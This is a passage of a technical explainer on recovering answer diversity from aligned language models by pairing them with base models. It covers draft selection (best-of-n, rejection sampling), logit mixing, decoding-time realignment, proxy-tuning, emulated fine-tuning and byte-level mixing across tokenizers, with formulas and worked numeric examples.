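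The comparison covered seven pairs of open base and aligned models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, most released in 2024 and 2025. In the tandem models, the aligned Qwen3-14B always selected among drafts from the base version of either Mistral-Small-24B or Qwen3-14B itself. The table gives the Vendi score, the effective number of different replies among the eight.

| Collection | Mistral base | Tandem, Mistral drafts | Mistral aligned | Qwen base | Tandem, Qwen drafts | Qwen aligned |
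|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 6.20 | 5.44 | 5.08 | 6.35 | 5.57 | 3.33 |
| WildChat | 5.98 | 5.06 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 4.98 | 3.27 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 6.21 | 5.27 | 5.34 | 6.31 | 5.21 | 3.16 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.07 | 3.95 | 3.86 | 5.01 | 3.94 | 2.31 |
| DialOp | 6.42 | 5.79 | 4.85 | 6.36 | not reported | 2.39 |

Every tandem model produced less diverse output than the base model that wrote its drafts, which contradicts the abstract's claim that tandem models achieve the best overall diversity as well as accuracy. With Qwen drafts, the tandem model kept 60 to 74 percent of the base model's diversity advantage over the aligned model. With Mistral drafts, it scored lower on diversity than the aligned Mistral model on both chat collections, although it was more diverse there by a second measure of similarity in meaning.

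In a control experiment, the aligned Qwen model both wrote the candidates and selected among them. The Vendi score was only 3.11 on Reddit, 2.82 on LMSYS-Chat and 2.06 on MultiWOZ, slightly lower than when the same model wrote replies with no selection. So the tandem model's variety comes from the base drafts, and selection reduces it somewhat.

Losing some variety may be an improvement, since nonsensical replies also count as variety. Each conversation has only one real human reply, so nobody knows how much eight people's replies would have differed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can also be more varied than the data it is meant to match.

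Kang and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the replies resemble human ones overall, using a score called MAUVE. MAUVE turns the replies into embeddings, groups them into clusters and compares how often human and model replies fall into each cluster. A score of 1 means the two collections are indistinguishable. The score drops if the model misses things people write or writes things they don't. But it uses one reply per conversation, so it can't detect a model that repeats itself when given the same prompt.

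On Reddit and the two chat collections, both base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, the tandem models between 0.92 and 0.97, and the corresponding aligned models between 0.62 and 0.90. Selection lowered scores by about 0.03 on Reddit and made almost no difference on the chats. DialOp scores were lower for all models, at 0.59 for the Mistral base model, 0.57 for the tandem and 0.49 for the aligned version.

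On MultiWOZ, the same selector raised the MAUVE score of Mistral's drafts from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered that of Qwen's drafts from 0.71 to 0.40, below the aligned Qwen model's 0.51. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and its main text presents MAUVE only for the other three large collections.

The clearest benefit of selection was in what replies do, such as making a request, greeting someone or giving information. Kang and colleagues used a classifier to label each turn in MultiWOZ this way, then compared how often people and models produced each label or sequence of labels. For single turns, the distance from the human frequencies was 0.18 for the Mistral base model, 0.20 for its aligned version and 0.09 for the tandem model, where 0 would be a perfect match. For sequences of three turns, the distances were 0.33, 0.35 and 0.28. The aligned model seems to pick replies that suit that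 point in the conversation, but Kang and colleagues had no human raters judge individual replies and did not otherwise measure the gain in quality.

### How many drafts selection needs

A selector can only return what the base model has written. If a share $p$ of the drafts is acceptable, the chance that $k$ independent drafts include at least one acceptable draft is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses this formula for repeated attempts at a problem, a measure known as *pass@k*. If 20 percent of drafts are acceptable ($p = 0.2$), a set of eight includes an acceptable one 83 percent of the time. In the other 17 percent of cases, even a perfect selector must return a bad answer. Getting above 95 percent takes fourteen drafts. A filter that keeps drawing until a draft passes needs an average of $1/p = 5$ drafts.

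The share of usable drafts is sometimes much lower. In Ericsson's power-failure test, it was 3.4 percent for the base model alone. At that rate, eight drafts would include a usable pair about a quarter of the time, and a filter would need roughly 30 drafts for each pair it kept.

Real selectors also miss good drafts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the success rate after selection. The gap is zero only if the selector finds a correct answer whenever the drafts include one.

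Counting only acceptable answers also changes the comparison of diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes measuring *effective semantic diversity*, the diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. If a fifth of base drafts are acceptable, ten drafts contain two acceptable answers on average. The aligned Llama model in Wang and colleagues' pilot gave 2.58 different answers in ten. Selecting among base drafts can exceed that only if the base model writes many more drafts than the user needs. Fifty drafts would supply ten acceptable answers, but these may vary less than the rejected drafts, since Choraria and colleagues found that correct maths solutions vary less than incorrect ones.

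### Choosing by threshold, by rank or by weighted chance

When several drafts are acceptable, the rule for choosing among them determines how much variety remains. In the earlier example of preference training, the three trip suggestions had rewards of 7.5 for the Grand Canyon, 7.3 for Maine and 7.2 for New Orleans.

A *threshold filter* accepts any draft whose reward reaches a set level. With the level at 7.0, all three suggestions pass, and the filter returns them exactly as often as the base model writes them. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, if a share $w$ of drafts passes, the filter divides the base probability of every passing answer by $w$ and sets all the others to zero, so the passing answers keep their relative proportions.

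*Best-of-n* draws $n$ drafts and returns the one with the highest reward. With eight drafts, it returns the Grand Canyon unless none of them suggests it, which has a probability of only $0.7^8$, or about 6 percent. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, so New Orleans would be returned just as rarely if it trailed by 0.001 points.

*Rejection sampling* draws one draft at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends on its reward. To reach the reward-weighted distribution that preference training aims for, the software accepts an answer with probability

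$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. When β is 0.1, it always accepts the Grand Canyon, accepts Maine 14 percent of the time and New Orleans 5 percent of the time, and otherwise draws again. This takes 2.7 drafts per answer on average.

| Answer | Base model, or filter at 7.0 | Rejection sampling, β = 1 | Rejection sampling, β = 0.1 | Best of 8 |
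|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon | 30% | 35% | 81% | 94% |
| Coast of Maine | 40% | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| New Orleans | 30% | 26% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| Chance that two runs agree | 34% | 34% | 68% | 89% |

The two columns for rejection sampling match the earlier figures for the aligned model because both procedures target the same distribution. If a selector uses the same rewards and the same β as preference training, it produces the same narrow answers with more computation. A base model restores variety only if the selector is less strict than training was, or to the extent that real training, including instruction tuning, narrowed the answers more than the formula requires.

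In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), a very large value of the parameter β accepts every draft, and a value near zero accepts only the one with the highest reward. The paper recommends a small β only when the reward model is accurate. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, and that true rejection sampling accepts very few drafts when the target distribution is far from the starting one.

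Nobody knows the highest possible reward for an open-ended prompt, and a program can't draw drafts forever. The algorithm in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) estimates the scale of the weights from a batch of drafts. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a version that stops after N rejections and returns one more base draft without checking it. With a 20 percent acceptance rate and a limit of eight, that would happen 17 percent of the time, and a lower limit would make it more frequent.

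### How far each rule moves from the base model

The KL divergence introduced earlier gives a way to compare the rules. For best-of-n, many papers stated the divergence from the base model as an exact formula. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=8$, the limit is 1.20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The actual value is close to this limit when the model has so many possible answers that eight drafts are unlikely to include a repeat. It can be much lower when a few answers dominate. In the trip example it is 0.97, and with two equally likely answers it never exceeds 0.69 for any $n$.

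A filter's divergence is exactly $\log(1/w)$, or 1.61 nats when a fifth of the drafts pass. Beirami and colleagues also compared win rates, meaning how often the selected answer has a higher reward than a fresh base draft, counting ties as half. The win rate for best-of-n is at most $n/(n+1)$, which is 89 percent for eight drafts. The filter's win rate is $1-w/2$, or 90 percent. So the filter moves further from the base model for almost the same win rate.

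Whether best-of-n preserves more diversity than the filter depends on how many drafts it uses. If the base model has a huge number of equally likely answers, a divergence of $D$ leaves a fraction $\exp(-D)$ of the original variety. The filter leaves 20 percent, best-of-8 leaves 30 percent and best-of-64 leaves 4 percent. Best-of-8 leaves more than the filter partly because it returns an unacceptable answer when all eight drafts are unacceptable. As the number of drafts grows, best-of-n keeps narrowing towards the single highest reward, while a filter keeps every answer that passes.

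Some selection rules fall between the two extremes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a rule that ranges from plain sampling to ordinary best-of-n, depending on one setting. Another rule picks the most unusual draft that meets a minimum quality. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses such a rule to choose training examples. The best version of the resulting model used 35 percent more distinct words than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at higher quality. Adjusting the quality requirement traded diversity smoothly against quality. This was a test of training, so it supports the rule but doesn't show how well it would work on a pool of base drafts.

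### The selector's own preferences

A selector that always returns the draft it ranks highest applies its own preferences to every answer. This matters more if it prefers typical or model-like text, and several studies suggest that it does.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared the ratings of eight language models with human ratings and related them to *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. The study concludes that models prefer familiar text.

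If that holds for the selector that Kang and colleagues used, the selector works against the purpose of the tandem model. They found that the aligned Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 86 on real Reddit comments and 3.3 on its own. A perplexity of 86 means that the model predicted each token about as well as if it were choosing among 86 equally likely ones. For the base version, the two figures were 13 and 21. A selector that favours familiar text would tend to pass over the drafts most like real Reddit comments. That might explain why the tandem model's MAUVE score fell on Reddit, though Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

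Familiarity probably explains only a small part of a judge's choices. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had models compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about -0.3 to -0.4 between preference and the difference in perplexity. A correlation of that size accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation.

The bias can still be severe in creative work. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters and a language model scored stories without knowing who wrote them. The human raters found human and model stories largely indistinguishable in quality. The language model strongly preferred the model-written stories and gave every one a perfect score for originality. Such a judge would be little use for ranking the model-like drafts in a pool, and it might reject the drafts that sound most human.

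Studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models from their own family, or models that behave like them. In a tandem model with a single base model, this bias can't affect which draft is chosen, because all the drafts have the same source. It could affect the choice if the drafts came from several models.

Selecting drafts with a reward model trained on human choices, instead of the aligned model, may not help much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that human annotators favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would therefore score conventional answers higher too.

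The aligned model might keep more of the novelty in the base model's drafts if its instructions ask for it. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a language model's ratings of novelty helped predict which of two passages expert readers preferred, while an established index based on counting n-grams added nothing to the prediction. A language model can evidently recognise some of the novelty that experts value.

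### Selection compared with preference training

If selecting from a base model's drafts worked as well as preference training, developers could skip the training and choose how much variety to give up. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that the language model needs no further training, and that only the reward model needs an update when people's preferences change.

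Best-of-n does very well on quality. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that its win rate is nearly the highest possible for a given KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues cite three experimental studies in which it matched or beat reinforcement learning on the same trade-off. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used method of preference training, tested best-of-n with up to 128 drafts and described it as a strong baseline that takes a lot of computation. But such comparisons usually start from an instruction-tuned model, and a raw base model would produce fewer acceptable drafts.

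Evidence on true base models comes mainly from maths and programming, where developers use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can check. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) summarises the usual finding that this training raises the success rate on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when both models get enough attempts. Choraria and colleagues' finding that the OLMo-3 base model leads after sixteen attempts fits this pattern.

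Training narrows a model's answers even on problems it has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers each model gave and found fewer after reinforcement learning, with an even lower count on unsolved questions. A selector can't improve the result when every draft has the same wrong answer.

A tandem model would not necessarily gain from the base model's lead, because pass@k assumes a perfect selector. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Pass@k* that when answers are numbers, a model can eventually guess the right one. They propose counting only the problems on which at least a set share of attempts succeed. This is closer to what a real selector needs, since a selector is more likely to find a correct answer that appears in a fifth of the drafts than one that appears once in a thousand.

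The lead is not universal, either. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning to write formal specifications of what programs should do. It stayed ahead of its fine-tuned starting version at every number of attempts, and at 256 attempts it solved 96.3 percent of the problems against 85.7 percent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting version missed, and missed only one that the starting version solved. On a task like this, a set of drafts from the starting version would be less likely to include a correct one for the selector to choose than an equally large set from the trained model.

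## How can the two models' next-token probabilities be mixed?

Logit mixing lets both models influence every token, whereas a selector has to accept or reject a whole draft and can lose an otherwise original answer because of one bad sentence. At each step, the base model and the aligned model each compute a next-token distribution from the text so far. The software merges the two distributions, draws a token from the result and adds it to the text that both models use in the next step.

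### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

There are two common ways to merge the distributions. The *arithmetic mixture* is a weighted average of the probabilities. For token $i$, it is

$$(1-w)\,\text{base}(i) + w\,\text{aligned}(i)$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the aligned model. The *geometric mixture* raises each probability to a power and multiplies the results:

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\text{base}(i)^{1-w}\,\text{aligned}(i)^{w}$$

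$Z$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so multiplying these powers is the same as taking a weighted average of the two models' logits. In practice, the software averages the logits and converts the result to probabilities with a softmax.

Suppose the text again reads "This summer you should visit", and the candidates are Maine, Utah, Ohio and a junk token, such as a stray piece of web-page code. The numbers are invented. Both mixtures weight the two models equally.

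| | Base | Aligned | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 40% | 90% | 65% | 72.6% |
| Utah | 30% | 8% | 19% | 18.7% |
| Ohio | 20% | 1.9% | 11% | 7.5% |
| Junk | 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Chance that two draws agree | 30% | 82% | 47% | 57% |
| Chance of no junk in 100 such tokens | under 0.01% | 90% | 0.6% | 30% |

In the arithmetic mixture, every token keeps at least half the probability that either model gives it. The base model gives the junk token 10 percent and the aligned model gives it 0.1 percent, so the mixture gives it about 5 percent. In the geometric mixture, a very low probability from either model sharply lowers the result. The junk token gets the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which is 1 percent before rescaling.

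The difference compounds over an answer, as the last row shows. The effect is smaller in real text, because the two models agree on most tokens and a base model rarely puts a tenth of its probability on junk. But even a small chance of junk at each token adds up over an answer of several hundred tokens.

The geometric mixture is also less varied at equal weights, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Lowering the aligned model's weight to 0.35 makes two draws from the geometric mixture agree 48 percent of the time, about as often as two draws from the arithmetic one. In this example, junk then has a probability of 2.4 percent, about half its probability in the arithmetic mixture.

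Sampling from the arithmetic mixture is equivalent to picking one of the two models at random for each token, with the mixture weights as probabilities, and sampling the token from that model. The turn-taking method of Wang and colleagues picks the model by a rule instead. If the model were picked at random only once per answer, each answer would be an ordinary base answer or an ordinary aligned one.

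The geometric mixture is also related to temperature. If the base model gave every token the same probability, mixing the two models with weight $w$ on the aligned model would be the same as running the aligned model at temperature $1/w$. A real base model also flattens the distribution, but it keeps the probability of most nonsensical tokens low.

### Mixing only the tokens that the aligned model would consider

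Limiting the mixture to the aligned model's most likely tokens excludes junk more strictly. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this *conformative decoding*. The method applies nucleus sampling to the aligned model with a threshold of 95 percent, then computes the geometric mixture over the remaining tokens and gives all others a probability of zero.

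In the example, Maine and Utah already cover 98 percent of the aligned model's distribution, so the shortlist contains only them. With equal weights, the mixture gives Maine 79 percent and Utah 21 percent. The aligned model alone, with the same shortlist, would give them 92 and 8 percent. The shortlist removes all the junk, but it also removes Ohio, a good answer that the base model would have produced one time in five.

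Peeperkorn and colleagues found that making the shortlist before mixing the distributions modestly increased the diversity of short stories for four of five model pairs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least diversity in alignment. Mixing the distributions before making the shortlist increased diversity further, but the text was often poor.

The shortlist also limits the method where it is most needed. If the aligned model gives one token a probability of 95 percent or more, only that token stays on the shortlist and the base model has no influence. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured a branching factor of about 1.2 at the start of aligned models' answers, roughly what results from putting 95 percent on one token and 5 percent on another, so the base model probably can't change many openings.

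The paper's text states that a higher value of the mixing parameter increases diversity, but in its formula that parameter is the weight on the aligned model, so a higher value should reduce diversity.

### What the weight does to alignment

The theory of preference training provides a second justification for the geometric mixture. Developers choose the penalty β before training, and trying another value normally means retraining the model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that mixing can approximate a model trained with a different penalty.

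The derivation rearranges the earlier formula for the ideal result of preference training, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the two models. Here "start" is the model from which that training began, and $Z$ is the rescaling constant:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right) = Z\,\frac{\text{aligned}(y)}{\text{start}(y)}$$

Now suppose that the developers had used the penalty $\beta/w$ instead. The exponent would have been $w\,r(y)/\beta$, which is the old exponent multiplied by $w$. The ideal model would therefore be proportional to

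$$\text{start}(y)\left(\frac{\text{aligned}(y)}{\text{start}(y)}\right)^{w} = \text{start}(y)^{1-w}\,\text{aligned}(y)^{w}$$

The factor $Z^w$ is the same for every answer, so rescaling the probabilities removes it and leaves the geometric mixture, applied to whole answers. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to doubling the penalty, and a weight of 0.1 to multiplying it by ten. This doesn't require the reward model, because the ratio of the two models' probabilities already contains the reward.

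In the earlier preference-training example with three trip suggestions, the aligned model trained with β = 0.1 suggested the Grand Canyon 81 percent of the time. Mixing it with its starting model at a weight of 0.5 lowers that to 58 percent and lowers the chance that two answers agree from 68 to 44 percent. Giving the aligned model a weight of 0.1 produces exactly the same probabilities as training with β = 1.

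Weights above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training. They push the mixture beyond the aligned model, so they should reduce variety further. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried weights of up to 10 and found that the text eventually lost coherence.

### From whole answers to single tokens

The derivation is exact for whole answers, but using it that way would require a sum over every possible answer, and there are too many to compute. Liu, Guo and colleagues instead apply the formula to each token, which is only an approximation.

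A made-up example with two-token answers shows where the error comes from. Both models give the first tokens X and Y a probability of 50 percent each. After X, their next-token probabilities are identical. After Y, the base model gives one continuation 90 percent and the other 10 percent, while the aligned model reverses these probabilities.

Mixing token by token at equal weights gives X and Y a 50 percent chance each, because the models agree on the first token's probabilities. Mixing whole answers raises the chance of X to 62.5 percent, because each answer that begins with Y has a low probability under one of the models, which reduces that answer's share of the mixture.

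In general, the exact probability of a token contains an additional factor, which sums over everything that could follow it:

$$\sum_{c}\text{start}(c)^{1-w}\,\text{aligned}(c)^{w}$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible continuations after that token, and each model's probability of $c$ is conditional on the text so far. For weights between 0 and 1, the sum is 1 if the models agree exactly about what follows, and smaller if they don't. In the example, it is 1 after X and 0.6 after Y. Token-by-token mixing leaves this factor out, so it too often picks tokens after which the models disagree. That matters more for an unusual story idea, which the models might continue very differently, than for a stock phrase.

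Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining models with different penalties and comparing them with mixtures. Their first task was artificial and rewarded a small model only for writing summaries of a certain length. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar ranges of summary lengths.

They then trained a larger model to summarise Reddit posts according to people's preferences, and used Google's PaLM 2 to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models generally had similar win rates, even at weights above 1. They also tested whether a model assigned a higher average probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this test, the mixtures stayed close to the retrained models at low weights but diverged from them as the weight rose above 1. Only weights below 1 are useful for regaining diversity,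 so the results are reassuring for that purpose, although none of these comparisons measured diversity.

*DeRaDiff* (2026) makes the same approximation for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. It reports that results are most stable for weights between 0 and 1.

Mixing can also help developers choose a penalty for retraining. Zephyr-7B is an aligned model from 2023, and its developers also published the instruction-tuned version that they applied preference training to. Liu, Guo and colleagues mixed the two models and found that the mixture with a weight of about 0.5 scored almost as well as the fully aligned model on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4 grades out of ten.

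They then retrained the model with the corresponding penalty, which halved the strength of preference training. Its accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems rose from 12.7 to 30.0 percent, regaining most of what it had lost from the instruction-tuned version's 36.5 percent. Its MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 7.37 to 7.23.

Averaging the two models' parameters instead of their logits would create a single model and avoid running both. Liu, Guo and colleagues also tried this on Zephyr, but the averaged models performed worse than the mixtures.

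### Mixing with the raw base model

Strictly, the derivation applies only to the model that preference training started from. This is usually an instruction-tuned model, as with Zephyr, rather than the raw base model. Mixing an aligned model with its instruction-tuned version can undo some of the narrowing caused by preference training, but it can't restore variety already lost during instruction tuning, which is often most of the loss.

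Liu, Guo and colleagues note that a pretrained model can replace the instruction-tuned one. The arithmetic is the same, but the result no longer corresponds to a different penalty on the developers' rewards.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, provide another interpretation. Any tuned model is the ideal result of preference training from its base model for some reward, whatever training it actually went through. That reward, with β set to one, is

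$$r(y) = \log\frac{\text{tuned}(y)}{\text{base}(y)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for the ideal model gives the tuned model, so the claim is true by construction. Mixing with the raw base model at weight $w$ therefore scales this implied reward down by a factor of $w$.

The implied reward covers everything that changed after pretraining, including raters' preferences but also the habits of answering the question, stopping when the answer is complete, and refusing dangerous requests. A single weight scales all of these together, so someone who lowers it to get more varied travel suggestions might also get answers that continue into a second question, as base models' answers do.

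This is one reason to vary the weight within an answer, or to use a shortlist as Peeperkorn and colleagues do. They also began every story with the first 20 tokens of a human-written one, so that the base model had a story to continue. These openings themselves add some variety, because each of the 50 stories for a prompt began differently.

### Proxy-tuning

A large base model may have no aligned version, or only one that its owner keeps private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, import the effect of alignment from a smaller pair of models. *Proxy-tuning* adds the difference between the small tuned and untuned models' logits to the large base model's logits:

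$$z = z_{\text{large base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{small tuned}} - z_{\text{small base}})$$

The bracketed term is the *offset*, which is positive for tokens that tuning made more likely in the small model and negative for tokens it made less likely. The weight $\alpha$ scales the offset, and Liu, Han and colleagues leave it at 1 in their main experiments.

One experiment combined the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models from the same 2023 family. On open-ended instructions, the large base model alone won only 3.7 percent of comparisons with a reference model's answers. With the offset from the smaller models, it won 88.0 percent, close to the 90.4 percent of Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model. On school maths problems, the offset raised accuracy from 9.6 to 32.0 percent, well short of the large chat model's 51.8 percent.

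The method was a way to gain alignment, not diversity. Its formula nevertheless contains the geometric mixture as a special case. If the "large" base model is the same model as the small one, the formula becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{tuned}}$$

which is the weighted average of logits from before, with α in place of $w$. Lowering α should therefore restore diversity in proxy-tuning for the same reason that lowering $w$ does in ordinary mixing.

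Suppose the small pair has the probabilities from the first example, while a larger base model prefers Utah. The larger model's probabilities are also invented.

| | Large base alone (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 20% | 46.9% | 74.1% |
| Utah | 50% | 40.3% | 21.9% |
| Ohio | 25% | 12.0% | 3.9% |
| Junk | 5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two draws agree | 36% | 40% | 60% |

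At full strength, the offset lets the small model's preference for Maine override the larger model's preference for Utah. Halving the offset makes the result nearly as varied as the large base model's own distribution, with less than a fifth of the junk. This won't always work so well on real distributions. If the offset favoured tokens to which the large base model gave low probability, a moderate α could even make the distribution flatter than a lower α would.

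Nobody seems to have measured how α affects the diversity of repeated answers. Liu, Han and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 2.0, but only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness rose steadily with α, but the share of answers that gave any useful information peaked at α = 0.4, probably because stronger tuning made the model decline to answer more often. In their instruction-following experiments, they always took the most probable token, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same answer. Measuring diversity would require random sampling.

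Their analysis of single tokens gives some idea of how the offset would affect variety. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability the offset raised most included "Here" (as in "Here are some of"), "Additionally" and "provide" (as in "I cannot provide"), which are typical of an assistant's style. In maths solutions, the offset changed probabilities more on the left-hand side of equations, which determines the calculation, than on the right-hand side, where only one result is correct.

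So proxy-tuning probably transfers the small model's habits along with its ability to follow instructions. Assistant-style openings can narrow even a base model's answers, as Fortier and colleagues found with metaphors about time. A lower α for the first few tokens might help, but this is untested.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the same formula a few months earlier, with α fixed at 1. They call the general method *emulated fine-tuning* and used it to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in later training. *Up-scaling* applies a small pair's offset to a large base model, as in proxy-tuning. They also tried the reverse, *down-scaling*, which applies a large pair's offset to a small base model.

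In one of their examples, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives high probability to places, but not specifically to the right one. The small base model gives high probability both to places and to his year of birth. Dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the base model's therefore gives a ratio that favours places over years. The large base model gives high probability to the correct city but, like the small one, may answer with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the correct city the most likely answer.

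Across three model families, a larger base model mainly made answers more accurate, while a larger pair of models for the offset mainly made them more helpful. This supports the idea behind all these mixtures, that a base model can contribute its knowledge and range while the offset contributes an assistant's behaviour. The experiments measured helpfulness, factual accuracy and harm, but not how much repeated answers differed.

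Mitchell and colleagues also replaced the single offset with a weighted average of two. They trained one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then adjusted the balance between them while generating text, without retraining. Training a small model on varied answers could in principle produce an offset for diversity, but they did not try this.

Subtracting a model's logits can greatly inflate the probability of a nonsensical token, a risk the simple geometric mixture doesn't have. Suppose such a token has a probability of 1 percent in the large base model, 0.001 percent in the small base model and 0.01 percent in the small tuned model. The small tuned model gives it ten times the probability that the small base model does, perhaps only because both estimate such rare events badly. The formula multiplies the large model's 1 percent by ten, which gives 10 percent before rescaling,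 far above the token's probability in any of the three models. In an ordinary geometric mixture with weights between 0 and 1, the value before rescaling always lies between the two models' probabilities.

To limit such errors, Mitchell and colleagues applied the large model's correction only to tokens on the small tuned model's shortlist. Other tokens kept the small tuned model's probability before rescaling. The benefit was slight at best. With a 95 percent shortlist, the number of factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289, but with a 90 percent shortlist it rose to 0.352. Raising diversity would give unlikely tokens more chances, which could make the problem more serious.

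### Models with different vocabularies

All these formulas add or multiply the scores of the same token in different models, so the models need a shared vocabulary. A base model and its aligned version usually have one, but models from different families usually don't. For example, one model might treat "hypothesis" as a single token while another splits it into "hyp" and "othesis", so their lists of possible next tokens don't match.

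Someone might still want to mix models from different families, for instance to pair a newer aligned model with an older base model trained before AI assistants had written so much of the web. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes this possible by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next *byte*. A byte is a unit of computer storage with 256 possible values. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character typically takes three. Every text is a sequence of bytes, whichever tokens a model uses, so bytes give all the models a common vocabulary.

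Cutting the text at the last letter and computing each model's next-token probabilities isn't enough, because the cut can fall in the middle of a token. After "Hello wor", the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.05 percent, because its training data never split "world" there. After "Hello" alone, it gives the whole token " world", including the leading space, a probability of 3 percent.

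The method, ByteSampler, therefore works with every token sequence that could cover the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end. If the text ends in "hypot", some of these sequences continue towards "hypothesis" and others towards "hypotenuse". ByteSampler adds up the probabilities of all sequences in which the next letter is "h", does the same for "e" and every other possible byte, and divides each sum by the total. It can then mix the resulting next-byte distributions from several models, draw one byte and repeat.

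ByteSampler discards every token sequence that the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, would never produce. Otherwise, the number of possible sequences could grow enormously with the length of the text. Because a tokenizer splits a given text in only one way, only one sequence remains except near the end of the text. The conversion is exact except for the small probability that a model gives to the discarded sequences. It works with most current open models, which build their tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding, but not with models that use some other types of tokenizer.

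Hayase and colleagues found that an arithmetic mixture of three small base models, from the Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.2 families, was more accurate than the best of the three on five of seven tasks. They also tested proxy-tuning across families by applying the offset from a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 pair to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. This combination reached 76.6 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 55.3 percent for the Llama model alone and 51.9 percent for the small tuned model. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, the combination scored 33.5 percent, the same as the small tuned model, while the Llama model alone scored below 1 percent.

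These tests measured accuracy and instruction-following, so we don't yet know whether a base model from another family adds useful variety. A mixing weight that works for tokens may also need adjusting for bytes, because step-by-step mixing doesn't account for how much the models will disagree later, and a ten-letter word that takes one step when mixing tokens takes ten when mixing bytes.

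## How do the two models take turns within one answer?

A turn-taking method picks which model writes the next token, word or segment, and leaves each model's distribution unchanged. Logit mixing, by contrast, changes the probability of every token, even where both models would produce the same word. In turn-taking, both models continue from the shared text, so a single unusual word from the base model can redirect an answer that the aligned model mostly writes. This works only if each model can continue text that the other has begun.

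### Where the two models agree

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and aligned models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the aligned model's text so far, then checked how highly the base model ranked the aligned model's next token.

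For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair, released in 2023, the aligned model's first-choice token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions, and was among the base model's top three at 92.2 percent. At that rate, about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer would fall outside the base model's top three. Two other 7-billion-parameter pairs gave similar results.

Most of the exceptions were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The words that carried information mostly matched. For example, when the answer to a question was a chihuahua, the base model's first choices included the name of the breed and most of the details about its size. The two models differed most in the opening words and less as the answer went on.

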